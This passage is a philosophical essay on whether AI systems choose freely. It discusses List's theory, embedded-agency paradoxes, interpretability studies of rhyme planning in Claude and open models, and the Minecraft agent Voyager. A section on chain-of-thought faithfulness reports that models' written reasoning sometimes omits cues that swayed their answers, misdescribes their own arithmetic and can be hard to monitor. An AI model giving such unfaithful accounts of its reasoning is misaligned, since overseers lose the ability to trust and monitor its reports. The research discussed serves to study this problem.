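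This verdict doesn't depend on how predictable the program is. List dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink in restaurants. His friends can predict his order because they know his reasons, but he still makes a choice each time. A chess program that picked its moves with a roulette wheel would be harder to predict, but we would have no more reason to say it chose them.

List's verdict applies less clearly to strong chess programs. One could write out the table that takes each position to the next in noughts and crosses, but for chess it would be impossibly long. People who watch a strong chess program explain its moves by what it is trying to achieve, such as winning a pawn or protecting its king. List says that a machine could qualify for free will if it is so complex that explaining it without goals becomes practically infeasible. By that standard, a strong chess program has a better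 case than he allows. He adds in a footnote that if the rule for getting from one position to the next has to mention the program's objective, one might argue that the explanation still uses the language of choice.

The standard also depends on who is explaining. McCarthy imagines superhuman Martians who predict a program's move by following the electrons through its circuits. If those Martians could do the same with human brains, they might not need to treat people as agents either. List can reply that the Martians would still miss patterns that hold across many arrangements of neurons, such as what two taxi drivers have in common when each takes a passenger to the requested destination. But the chess program also shows such patterns, because it would defend its queen on any make of computer.

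List leaves open whether any existing system, such as an agent built on a language model, satisfies his conditions.

### Is the openness real?

Peter van Inwagen's consequence argument, published in 1975, is the best-known case that free will is incompatible with determinism. If determinism is true, everything a person does follows from the distant past and the laws of nature. Nobody controls the laws or what happened before they were born, so nobody controls what follows from them, including their own actions. In the chess program's case, the code, the position and the laws of physics together guarantee the knight move, and the program controls none of them.

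The argument relies on the principle that if something isn't up to me, and it isn't up to me that this leads to a certain result, then the result isn't up to me. Compatibilists who read "could" conditionally reject this principle, since on their reading my action can be up to me even though the past guarantees it. List accepts that free will requires real alternatives, but says the argument rules them out only at the level of physics, where nobody should expect to find them. He looks instead at whether the agent's state as an agent left more than one action open.

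An incompatibilist can answer that this openness is only ignorance. "She wants a hot drink" leaves tea and coffee open because it omits whether her brain is in *a*₁ or *a*₂. Anyone who knew which state it was in could say which drink she would make. Similarly, a person holding a sealed envelope may not know what the letter inside contains, even though it is already written.

List has three replies. He thinks anyone who is a realist about the properties that biology or economics needs should equally be a realist about the options that theories of choice need. He also points out that indeterminism at the level of the agent means, by definition, that the agent-level state doesn't fix what comes next. Saying that the microstate does fix it only repeats that the system is deterministic at the lower level. Finally, he and Marcus Pivato showed that a world could consistently have an endless series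 of levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic. Such a world would have no bottom level to settle whether it was deterministic.

The reply about definitions is correct but doesn't remove the worry, because the critic doubts that openness in this sense is worth having. The endless series of levels can't help the chess program, because an engineer can save and restore the bits in the computer's memory that underlie its moves, and each time the program will move the knight again. List's first reply is the strongest. If it succeeds, it shows that the options are as real as unemployment. But McCarthy, who also thinks that machines can have choices, describes the openness more modestly. He says that two moves may both seem possible to a human spectator who can't calculate the program's next move, and he calls this view of the program a "nondeterministic approximation".

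Another objection is that List's openness may be only chance. In *Free Will: Real or Illusion* (2020), a debate between List and two critics, the philosopher Gregg Caruso describes Farah, who has good reasons to go to a meeting and equally good reasons to call in sick and spend the day with a friend. If her state of mind leaves both options open, rerunning the same morning could produce either result, and nothing about her settles which. If her reasons do settle it, as Luther's seem to have done, her psychology determines her action and List's own condition is not met.

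List replies that being able to do either thing is not the same as choosing at random. Farah goes to the meeting because she endorses going, and her intention makes the difference, though she could still have called in sick. This shows that her action can reflect her reasons, but the same problem arises before she forms the intention. If her reasons are equally balanced until then, only some detail of her brain unrelated to those reasons seems to make her choose the meeting. In this respect the chess program controls its moves better than Farah controls her choice, since its scores always determine which move it makes.

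The psychologist Cory Clark, List's other critic, denies that social scientists need undetermined choices in their explanations. A researcher who wants to know why someone chose tea looks for causes such as upbringing, genes, price and the time of day, and isn't satisfied with "she wanted tea". List accepts that he would be wrong if a deterministic theory of human psychology explained behaviour properly, but he doesn't think anyone has such a theory.

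### Autonomy, responsibility and consciousness

A developer whose trading program ruins its customers might want to say that the program, not the company, made the decision. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* warns that List's theory invites such excuses because it doesn't distinguish functional autonomy from the kind of free will that makes someone responsible. A system with functional autonomy pursues its goals flexibly without a person directing each step. The paper reserves strong free will for systems that can revise their ultimate goals in light of their values. It argues that this requires conscious experience and emotions such as guilt, because a system without feelings can't care about its values. Moral responsibility also requires sensitivity to norms. The paper places all current AI at the level of functional autonomy.

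List does distinguish free will from responsibility. He thinks responsibility requires both free will and the capacity for moral thought, and that great apes probably have free will without responsibility. On his view, a trading program with free will might still bear no responsibility. He also calls free will an emergent phenomenon, though the paper claims he rejects emergence. The critics have a stronger objection about the origin of goals. List's conditions don't restrict where a system's goals come from, so a program could satisfy them while pursuing a goal its developer typed in. Caruso makes a similar argument about people. He thinks they are no more responsible for what they do than the victim of an implanted desire, because they didn't choose their genes or upbringing either. Anyone who accepts that argument can't use the origin of a machine's goals to distinguish it from a person.

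The paper cites surveys in which people ascribed free will to robots only when they thought the robots were conscious. Those surveys measure how people use the term, not whether that use is correct. List thinks consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. He allows that a being without experience could act for reasons, and that a being with experiences could be entirely passive.

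In *Choice Paralysis*, MacBride (2023) argues that nothing can choose without consciousness, because its options would have no definite meaning. To an outsider, "I want to make a replica of Thoreau's desk at Walden Pond" could mean that the original desk stood at Walden Pond or that the speaker wants to build the replica there. The speaker knows which is meant, and MacBride thinks this is because having the thought feels a certain way. He applies this to Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose during the war between joining the Free French forces in England and staying with his grieving mother. The student thinks "I love my mother", and knows what this means because he knows what it is like to love her. MacBride argues that if the student had no experiences, the thought would have no definite content, so he couldn't judge which option suited his desires and might never be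 able to choose.

This would fill a gap in the case that machines are mere tools. Searle tied aboutness to consciousness, and MacBride extends that link to choice. But an ambiguity that an outsider can't resolve needn't paralyse the system. The chess program's number for a bishop may have several interpretations, but the program moves the bishop correctly under any of them. MacBride can answer that it moves without choosing, but then something other than paralysis has to explain why it isn't choosing. His argument also assumes that only experience can give a thought definite content, and he argues against theories on which the right causal connections can do so. List concedes that free will would require consciousness if intentional agency did, but he prefers a definition of agency that doesn't assume this.

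### An agent that reasons about its own program

The chess program can compare its moves without trouble because it tries each one on a copy of the board. It never has to consider what its own code implies about the move it will make. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how comparing options can go wrong for an agent that does consider this. Their agent must take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note. Its goal is to get as much money as possible, and it knows both the setup and its own program.

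The program spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get *x*, and if I take the ten I get *y*". If it finds one with *x* larger than *y*, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. This looks safe, since the ten is worth more. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the five it gets 5, and if the program takes the ten it gets 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof and that the agent's search finds it.
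2. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the five.
3. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It doesn't take the ten. In standard logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent can work this out, because it knows its own program.
6. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
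7. So P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The statement the agent proved, "If I take the ten I get 0", is true in the logician's sense, but only because the agent doesn't take the ten, and it doesn't take the ten because it proved this. Demski and Garrabrant call such a statement a spurious counterfactual. It is absurd as a guide to action, because someone who took the ten would get ten dollars. The agent may not learn this from experience, because if it always avoids an option, it may never find out what it would have got.

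Some obvious repairs fail. Looking for short proofs first doesn't ensure that the agent finds the sensible ones early, because spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer as the world becomes harder to predict. A little uncertainty doesn't help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces this problem can still go wrong in the same way when it reasons about the case where it does.

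McCarthy's cut gives the right answer here. If someone feeds "take the ten" into the agent's output line, ten dollars arrive, and nobody needs to know what the agent would have done. But the cut works only if the agent affects the world through that line alone. Suppose a second copy of the program faces the same choice in another room, and the agent's reward depends on what both copies take. Cutting one copy's line doesn't change the other copy's choice, even though both run the same code and would make the same choice.

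*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a related weakness in an agent that obeys any proof about its own behaviour. A proof that it will take the five would make it take the five, so by Löb's theorem such a proof again exists, and the agent could find it or be given it by an adversary. The remedy is to build the agent to defy such proofs, so that if it ever proved it would take the five, it would take the ten. As long as its reasoning is sound, it will then never find such a proof, because the conclusion would be false. It therefore can't deduce which note it will take before it has decided.

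## The planned rhyme: does a language model weigh alternatives before it writes?

A chess program compares moves because a programmer told it to list and score them. Nobody gave a language model a list of things it might say. It produces text one token at a time, so it might seem to consider only different next words. Rhyming verse is a good test, because the second line of a couplet has to make sense and end in a certain sound. A writer who ignores the ending until the last word may find that no rhyme fits. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company had released in October 2024, deals with this problem.

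### "Rabbit" or "habit"

Researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Internal states for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, choosing a word that suited both the rhyme and the carrot only when it reached the end of the line.

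When the researchers suppressed the state for "rabbit", the model wrote towards "habit". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes one result, "His hunger was a powerful habit", in which the middle of the line changed along with the last word. The researchers could also insert a word unrelated to the poem. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had originally written a line ending in "night". With "green" inserted at the line break, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" inserted, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

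Lindsey and colleagues inserted these two words in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases, though one of the lines they print as a success ends in "hare". In the carrot poem, the same kind of change had an effect only when made at the line break.

### Finding the features

A single unit in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated calculations, so its activity is hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the model's calculations with 30 million replacement units, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. To find out what a feature represents, they looked at the passages in which it was active. If those passages all contained the word "green", including misspellings of it, they labelled the feature "green".

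For a given prompt, the researchers then drew a diagram of which features made others more active, from the words of the first line to the last word of the second. The diagram describes the imitation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it only suggests how the original model works. To test this, they changed the corresponding activations in the original model and looked at what it wrote.

The researchers report that their method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes. Even in these, the method captures only a small fraction of what the model does. The second network is an imperfect copy, and it doesn't explain attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one token to another. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the method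 missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. The experiment therefore establishes that the model sometimes plans a rhyme, but not how often.

### Two candidates and a comparison

The model used "habit" when "rabbit" was suppressed, so it did have an alternative ready. But the chess program also compares what its alternatives could lead to. The rhyme experiment doesn't show that the model composed a line for each word and then chose the better one. "Rabbit" may have been more active because the first line mentions a carrot. A person who thinks of two words and says the one that comes to mind more strongly has hardly weighed them.

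The model did come close to meeting the weaker requirement for choice, though, which is selecting an action as a means to something. The features for "rabbit" promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like" several words before "rabbit" appeared. Chance played no part in this example, because the software took the most likely token at every step, so the example doesn't settle whether a random draw could ever count as choosing.

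### Did the planned word make the difference?

The suppression experiment tests the first of List's two requirements for causal control, that the action would not have happened without the state behind it. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended differently. However, they suppressed it by pushing its activity below zero, to a negative multiple of its usual value. That is a stronger change than removing the feature, and the model might have behaved differently if "rabbit" had just not come up.

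Inserting words into other poems tests the second requirement, that the state has the same effect in similar circumstances. The 70% success rate is impressive because the circumstances were mostly unfavourable. "Green" doesn't rhyme with "light", and a poem about the moon has no obvious reason to mention a rabbit. Some of the failures may not count against the planned word, since List asks only about *similar* circumstances. The published rate is for inserted words, and the more relevant figure would be how often a line ended with the planned word when nobody had inserted it, across many poems like the one about the carrot.

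List also distinguishes an agent's intention from the exact state of its neurons. To apply this distinction to the model, researchers would have to vary its other activations while keeping "rabbit" active, and check whether the line still ended in "rabbit". The "green" feature offers some evidence, because it came from one poem and worked in others. The experiments did not test anything like a desire. They changed which word the model wrote towards, but the prompt always supplied the request for a rhyming couplet.

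### Repeating the experiment on other models

Maar and colleagues point out that outsiders can't repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because the model is proprietary. They devised a simpler method and applied it to 23 models with public weights and between 1 and 32 billion parameters. To change a couplet's rhyme, such as from "sick" to "pain", they averaged the activations at the end of first lines with each rhyme. They then added 1.5 times the difference between the two averages to the activations at a single token of a new poem.

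This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Maar and colleagues also gave the models only the second line of a couplet, without its last word, and had them fill it in. All the models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, even without the first line, so the rest of the second line must have been leading towards it. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in language models, even small ones. Callum McDougall, one of the four researchers, is also an author of the Anthropic paper.

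Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter definition of planning, in which an internal state must cause a later word and also cause the model to prepare for that word. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should write "an" if "accountant" is coming. The largest of the five Qwen-3 models they examined internally, with 14 billion parameters, usually chose the right article in such cases. Features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and suppressing such features made "an" less likely.

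The same models did worse with couplets. By changing features for the sound of the rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen got the larger models to switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The middle of the line changed too, but the new wording didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the old wording. These models seemed to represent the required sound without wording the line to lead to it. Ameisen works at Anthropic, and Hanna did the research on an Anthropic fellowship.

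The most independent test comes from two Stanford researchers. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) first trained linear probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the activations at the line break. The probes worked well in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. In ordinary prose, probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies alone.

They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). It had almost no effect in every other model they tried, even though the probes could read the rhyme at the line break. Those models switched only when the researchers replaced the activations at the last word of the first line. They apparently get the rhyme from "fright" each time they use it. As with the Othello network,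 a probe can find information in a place where the model doesn't use it.

This weakens the claim that planning is universal. Maar and colleagues' method also worked best at the last word of the first line, and in most models had little effect at the line break. Changing the state at "fright" may just make the model treat the first line as if it ended in another word. The model could then look back at that line repeatedly as it writes the second, without storing a plan. Size alone doesn't explain which models store a plan at the line break, since Llama-3.1-70B doesn't and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B does.

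### When the model writes out its reasoning

Many recent models write a long "chain of thought" before they answer. This text may list several options with reasons for and against each, which looks much more like deliberation than two active rhyme words do. But a model could write a convincing discussion of the options after something else had settled the answer.

Claude 3.5 Haiku gives a wrong account of its own arithmetic. When it adds 36 and 59, one set of features computes a rough sum, near 92, while another computes the last digit, 5, and together they give 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues explain that it learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add. In this case the explanation came after the answer, so it couldn't have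 caused the answer.

When the reasoning comes first, researchers can test its influence by changing it, which amounts to testing List's first requirement. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with an earlier generation of models. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists their four tests:

- They asked for an answer without any reasoning, to see whether it was the same.
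- They inserted mistakes into the reasoning, which should change the answer if the model relies on it.
- They reworded the reasoning without changing its meaning, which should leave the answer alone.
- They replaced the reasoning with meaningless tokens, to see whether the answer survived.

The models relied heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

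Another kind of test adds a cue to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that such cues could change a model's answer even though its reasoning didn't mention them and often gave other grounds for the suggested answer. According to Maar and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* found the same in newer models trained to reason.

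These newer models do seem to report more faithfully what influenced their answers. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) put cues into multiple-choice exam questions and checked whether the models described the cues' influence. Three reasoning models described it much more reliably than any of the ordinary models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chua and Evans warn that the tasks were artificial and measured only one aspect of faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also finds reasoning models generally more faithful, but not entirely so. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that reasoning can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors.

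The tests with cues measure whether the written reasoning is a complete report, not whether it causes the answer. Suppose a student sees that her neighbour has ticked C, writes an argument for C that doesn't mention the neighbour, and then ticks C herself. The argument may have had no effect on her choice, or she might have ticked something else if she couldn't make it work. Only changing the argument could show which. Lanham and colleagues' tests change the reasoning itself, so they are better evidence about choice than the tests with cues. In those tests, written weighing sometimes affected the answer and sometimes didn't.

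People aren't fully reliable witnesses to their own choices either. In experiments on "choice blindness", they give reasons for choices they didn't make.

### Contents that a model can report and use

By July 2026, researchers at Anthropic had a way to look for alternatives that a model doesn't write down. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) searched for internal states that a model is disposed to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in its activations affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 texts. They combined the result with the weights that normally turn the final layer into words, so that they could take the activations at any point in a text and score every word in the vocabulary. A high score for "spider" means that such activations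 tend, across many contexts, to make the model write "spider" immediately or later.

The researchers then swapped one word's pattern for another's. When asked to think of a sport and name it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "soccer", but it answered "rugby" after they replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby". The patterns also represented steps that the model never wrote down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal first. "Spider" scored highly in the middle layers, and replacing its pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, these swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

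They also tested rhyme again. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model already represented "fight" at the start of the next line, which it ended with "the coming fight". When they replaced that representation with "light", the line ended with "morning light", so the planned word had influenced the word before it.

These patterns never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, and much of what a model does doesn't seem to depend on them. When researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" as Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, it identified the passage as French. Asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

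Removing the strongest of these patterns reduced the model's performance on two-step questions to nearly zero, but it could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions. It also did much better on mathematical problems when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps replaces work that the model would otherwise have to do internally. This is further evidence that written reasoning can help produce an answer.

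The method finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its inventors regard it as an approximation. They compare the patterns to the "global workspace" in a theory in which information becomes conscious when many processes in the brain can use it, but they take no position on whether the models experience anything. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, assess the work at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They see close parallels with the brain but urge caution, partly because the model has no body and no lasting memory of events.

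Outsiders have begun to check the results. In the commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicates some of them on a model with public weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

One of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments comes closer to a choice between options than the rhymes do. They showed a model past choices between A and B, ending with A, and told it that the outcome had made it happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch, then answer with one letter. The prompt mentioned both strategies, but only the one that suited the outcome was strongly present inside the model. When they swapped the two strategies inside the model, it answered B after a happy outcome and A after a sad one.

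In this example, the selected strategy makes a difference to the action. But the swap removes one strategy and installs the other in a single step, so it doesn't test List's two requirements separately. It also doesn't show how the model arrived at the strategy, because the patterns reveal only the result of the selection, not a comparison of what would follow from A and from B. The prompt included both options and stated whether the model was happy.

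## The Minecraft agent Voyager: is a goal-directed system choosing?

Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, had to come up with its own tasks, whereas in the experiments on Claude the prompt supplied the request or the options. Wang, Xie and colleagues chose Minecraft for *Voyager* (2023) because it has no set goal or story. Players explore a large landscape, collect materials and make things, usually starting with wooden tools and working up through stone and iron to diamond.

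### How Voyager finds and does a task

Voyager consists of ordinary code around GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of the time, whose weights Wang and colleagues never changed. *VoyagerVision* (2025), which describes a later system, divides Voyager into a curriculum agent that picks tasks, an action agent that writes code and a critic. All three are GPT-4 with different prompts. They work in a loop:

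1. The software tells GPT-4 what the player's character is carrying, what is nearby, how healthy and hungry it is, and which tasks it has completed or failed. GPT-4 proposes the next task. In a desert, for example, it might suggest collecting sand and cactus before looking for iron.
2. GPT-4 writes a program for the task. The prompt includes the five most relevant programs from a library of earlier successes.
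3. The software runs the program and returns any error messages. When GPT-4 tried to make an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in the game, the error led it to make a wooden axe instead.
4. A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the character has completed the task and, if not, suggests what to change.
5. A successful program goes into the library. After four failed rounds, GPT-4 proposes a different task.

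The prompt for the first step contains the sentence "My ultimate goal is to discover as many diverse things as possible". Wang and colleagues wrote it, although it is in the first person. *VoyagerVision* adds that the prompt focuses on collecting resources, from wood to diamond.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier agents. The table shows how many rounds, on average, Voyager and AutoGPT took to make their first tool of each kind. AutoGPT is a popular agent that breaks a goal into smaller ones.

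| | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one of three runs |

Wang and colleagues had to adapt the other agents to Minecraft themselves, and each figure comes from at most three runs. In a new world with an empty inventory, Voyager also succeeded every time at four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. AutoGPT completed none of them until the researchers gave it Voyager's library.

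Voyager made some odd mistakes. It set itself the task of making a copper sword, which the game doesn't have, and tried to burn cobblestones as fuel. Its critic once didn't recognise a piece of spider string as proof that the character had beaten a spider.

### Martela's argument for free will

Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, argued in 2025 that Voyager has free will of a kind. *Artificial intelligence and free will* (Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, 2025) reproduces the abstract of his paper. In his view, a system has "functional free will" if an observer can't understand and predict what it does without assuming that it meets List's three conditions: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control. He doesn't claim that such a system is conscious, or that it has "physical free will",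 meaning intentions that alter physical chains of cause and effect.

Voyager looks like a good candidate for a system that chooses. Its behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal, since it collects more planks when it finds that it can't make sticks without them. It settles on one of many possible tasks, and a different task leads to a different program. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's proposals with random tasks, Voyager found 93% fewer items, so its success depended on which tasks it pursued.

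Martela's other example is Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* says that Spitenik has the cognitive abilities of today's drones, and that Martela considers both examples broadly applicable to current agents that use language models. Spitenik illustrates what functional free will would mean in a weapon, but it can't be evidence that real drones have it, because Martela decides how Spitenik behaves and can describe behaviour that only makes sense as the pursuit of a goal.

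Martela's strongest claim is that ascribing goals, alternatives and intentions is the only viable way to explain such systems. List rejected a similar explanation of a simple chess program because a mechanical description was just as good. Nobody could write out GPT-4's responses to every possible prompt in that way. But Voyager can also be explained by the goals of the people who wrote GPT-4's training text. The software prompts GPT-4 for a task that would suit a player with stone tools, and GPT-4 returns the kind of task that people who write about Minecraft recommend to such players. Both explanations are needed, because this one accounts better for the copper sword, which sounds like something a player would make, while Martela's accounts better for Voyager's repeated attempts to fix a failed program.

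List considers Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own, but he offers a framework for deciding whether an AI system has free will and doesn't claim that any current system does. He also rejects the distinction between functional and physical free will, because it could suggest that the functional kind is inferior. For List, free will exists only at the level of agents, so people don't have the physical kind either. In his view, a machine that met his conditions would simply have free will, rather than a "functional" version of it.

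Martela's method also relies entirely on observation from outside. *Interrogating artificial agency* argues that anyone who wants to know whether a system is an agent must consider its architecture as well as its behaviour. Voyager's architecture includes the sentence about its ultimate goal, which someone who only watched the game would never see.

### Keshet's argument against

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that no such system acts freely. His argument is about transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models.

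1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency.
2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
3. Such agency is a form of free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems lack both intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action, so they lack free will in that sense.
5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

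"Intrinsic" intentionality is what other philosophers call original intentionality. Agency is commitment-bearing if an agent's actions express commitments that they can justify or repudiate. For example, someone who deliberately deceives a friend has to answer for it, whereas someone who knocks the friend over during an epileptic seizure doesn't. An action is self-attributed if the agent regards it as their own.

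Martela could accept the conclusion, because he too denies that free will is sufficient for moral responsibility. In ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he compares an AI agent to a dog that attacks a child. People blame the dog and try to train it, but its owner is still responsible, and Martela thinks the developer of a drone is likewise mainly responsible for it. So he and Keshet disagree more about free will than about who is responsible. List separates free will from moral responsibility, which would let someone reject the third premise and hold that Voyager chooses but isn't morally responsible.

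Keshet's title refers to the random draw by which a model often picks its next token. He argues that the draw makes the output less certain but doesn't make the model its author. This is right, but it has little bearing on whether Voyager chooses, because Wang and colleagues had almost eliminated the randomness. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls the randomness by raising each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results. They used a temperature of 0 for writing and checking code, which means always taking the most likely token, and 0.1 for proposing tasks. At 0.1, if the model gives one token a probability of 0.5 and another 0.4, the software picks the first about nine times as often as the second, since (0.5/0.4)¹⁰ is about 9.3.

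A random draw could matter when two options are equally good. *Artificial Intelligence and Agency* uses the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea that an agent can break a tie by willing something to be a reason for one option. A person with two equally attractive job offers might commit herself to living near her sister and make that her reason for taking one of them. According to the paper, AI systems instead use logic, mathematics, arbitrary rules or randomness. Voyager's software would settle an exact tie between two tokens without any new reason. But people also break many ties arbitrarily, such as when they take one of two identical tins from a shelf, so this test would at most distinguish some human choices from Voyager's.

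### Do models lack original intentionality?

Most of Keshet's case depends on his fourth premise. He supports it partly by pointing out that training rewards a model only for predicting tokens. But the Othello network learned to represent a board when trained that way, and natural selection produced animals with beliefs even though it rewards only survival and reproduction. List cites Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that beliefs may help a model predict text, and that whether models have any is largely an empirical question.

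Keshet also appeals to Searle, but Searle's argument leaves open whether running a program could bring about something that understands. Following Harnad, Keshet says that a model trained only on text works in a closed domain of symbols. GPT-4 inside Voyager still receives only text, but the text depends on what happens in the game. If the character tries to make an iron chestplate, GPT-4 may receive a message that the character needs seven more ingots. Once the character has found them, the message stops appearing and the program succeeds. The word "ingot" is therefore causally connected to something outside the text, even though the ingots are virtual.

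Keshet could reply that people wrote the error messages, so the connection still depends on human interpretation. He also cites evidence that models that process both text and images often rely on the text and neglect the image. This suggests that their grounding is poor, but it doesn't show that they have none.

His deeper objection is that a state must have meaning *for the system itself*. He grants that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, but doesn't specify what a physical system would need to have it. If it needs consciousness, the premise is plausible for current models, but then the argument depends on consciousness, and the facts about sampling and training add little. If it needs only the right connections between perception, inference and action, Voyager has some of them. Keshet rejects functionalism because matching inputs and outputs isn't enough for meaning, but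 Rey's answer to Searle's stomach example applies here too.

His claim about self-attributed action is more convincing. Voyager keeps a record of its completed and failed tasks, which GPT-4 uses to decide what to try next. The critic compares the result with the task, and without this check Voyager found 73% fewer items. But a lift can record its faults without regarding them as its own. Keshet says that a person who makes a promise can recognise whether she has kept it, and can also stand by it or repudiate it. Voyager can recognise whether it has completed a task, but nothing in the published system resembles being bound by one, since the software just requests a new task after four failures.

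Many compatibilists require agents to respond to reasons, and Keshet adds that models don't meet even this requirement, because statistical correlations govern what they do. But behaviour might be both statistical and responsive to reasons, just as a person's decision might be both chemical and reasonable. When GPT-4 learned from a message that the game had no acacia axe, it changed the part of the program that the message concerned. This is the right response to a reason, whether or not GPT-4 recognised it as one.

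### Goals that come from being alive

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that only living things have goals of their own. They are "autopoietic", meaning that they continually make their own parts. A cell, for example, makes proteins and membranes, which keep it alive so that it can make more. This gives living things the basic goal of staying alive, and even a bacterium acts on it when it swims towards food. Jaeger doesn't think this takes any thought or intention.

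An algorithm, by contrast, gets its instructions, data and objective from people. Jaeger grants that it can select tasks without direct human control, but says it always acts on somebody's behalf. He adds that organisms live in a "large world" of ambiguous and badly defined problems, while algorithms live in a "small world" where everything is defined in advance. He concludes that language models will never set their own goals and that algorithms will always be tools.

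Voyager fits the claim about where goals come from. Wang and colleagues gave it its ultimate goal, and GPT-4 isn't harmed if the character in the game starves. Voyager fits the claim about small worlds less well. Minecraft has exact rules, but the goal to "discover as many diverse things as possible" is vague, and Voyager turned it into particular tasks that suited its situation. Results were worse with a list of tasks that people wrote in advance, partly because the list wasn't adapted to that situation.

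Jaeger has identified a real difference between organisms and programs, but it doesn't determine whether something can choose. A bacterium has what he calls natural agency, but it doesn't compare possible actions in the way people think a choice requires. Many human goals, such as finishing a crossword, have little to do with staying alive. A defender of Jaeger could reply that all human goals ultimately grew out of the need to survive, but that wouldn't explain why a goal with a different origin couldn't guide a choice.

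*How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* uses the biologist Keith Farnsworth's definition of agency, which doesn't mention staying alive. An agent must be a definite entity that is free to take at least two viable alternatives. A non-random process inside it must generate its "will", the immediate cause of its action, and in similar circumstances it might generate a different will and so act differently. Whether Voyager meets the requirement about an internal process depends on what counts as inside. GPT-4 generates each task, but from a prompt that people wrote. Farnsworth doubts that present robots qualify. According to List, he thinks the main obstacle is that they aren't "Kantian wholes", things whose parts exist through and for one another, which brings his view close to Jaeger's.

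### Extensions of the people who start them

The philosopher Sven Nyholm objects that machines don't act on their own. In a 2018 passage that List quotes, he says we should understand their agency as collaboration, in which people initiate, supervise and manage what the robots do. On this view, a self-driving car acts only as an extension of the people who operate it, because it goes nowhere until somebody gives it a destination.

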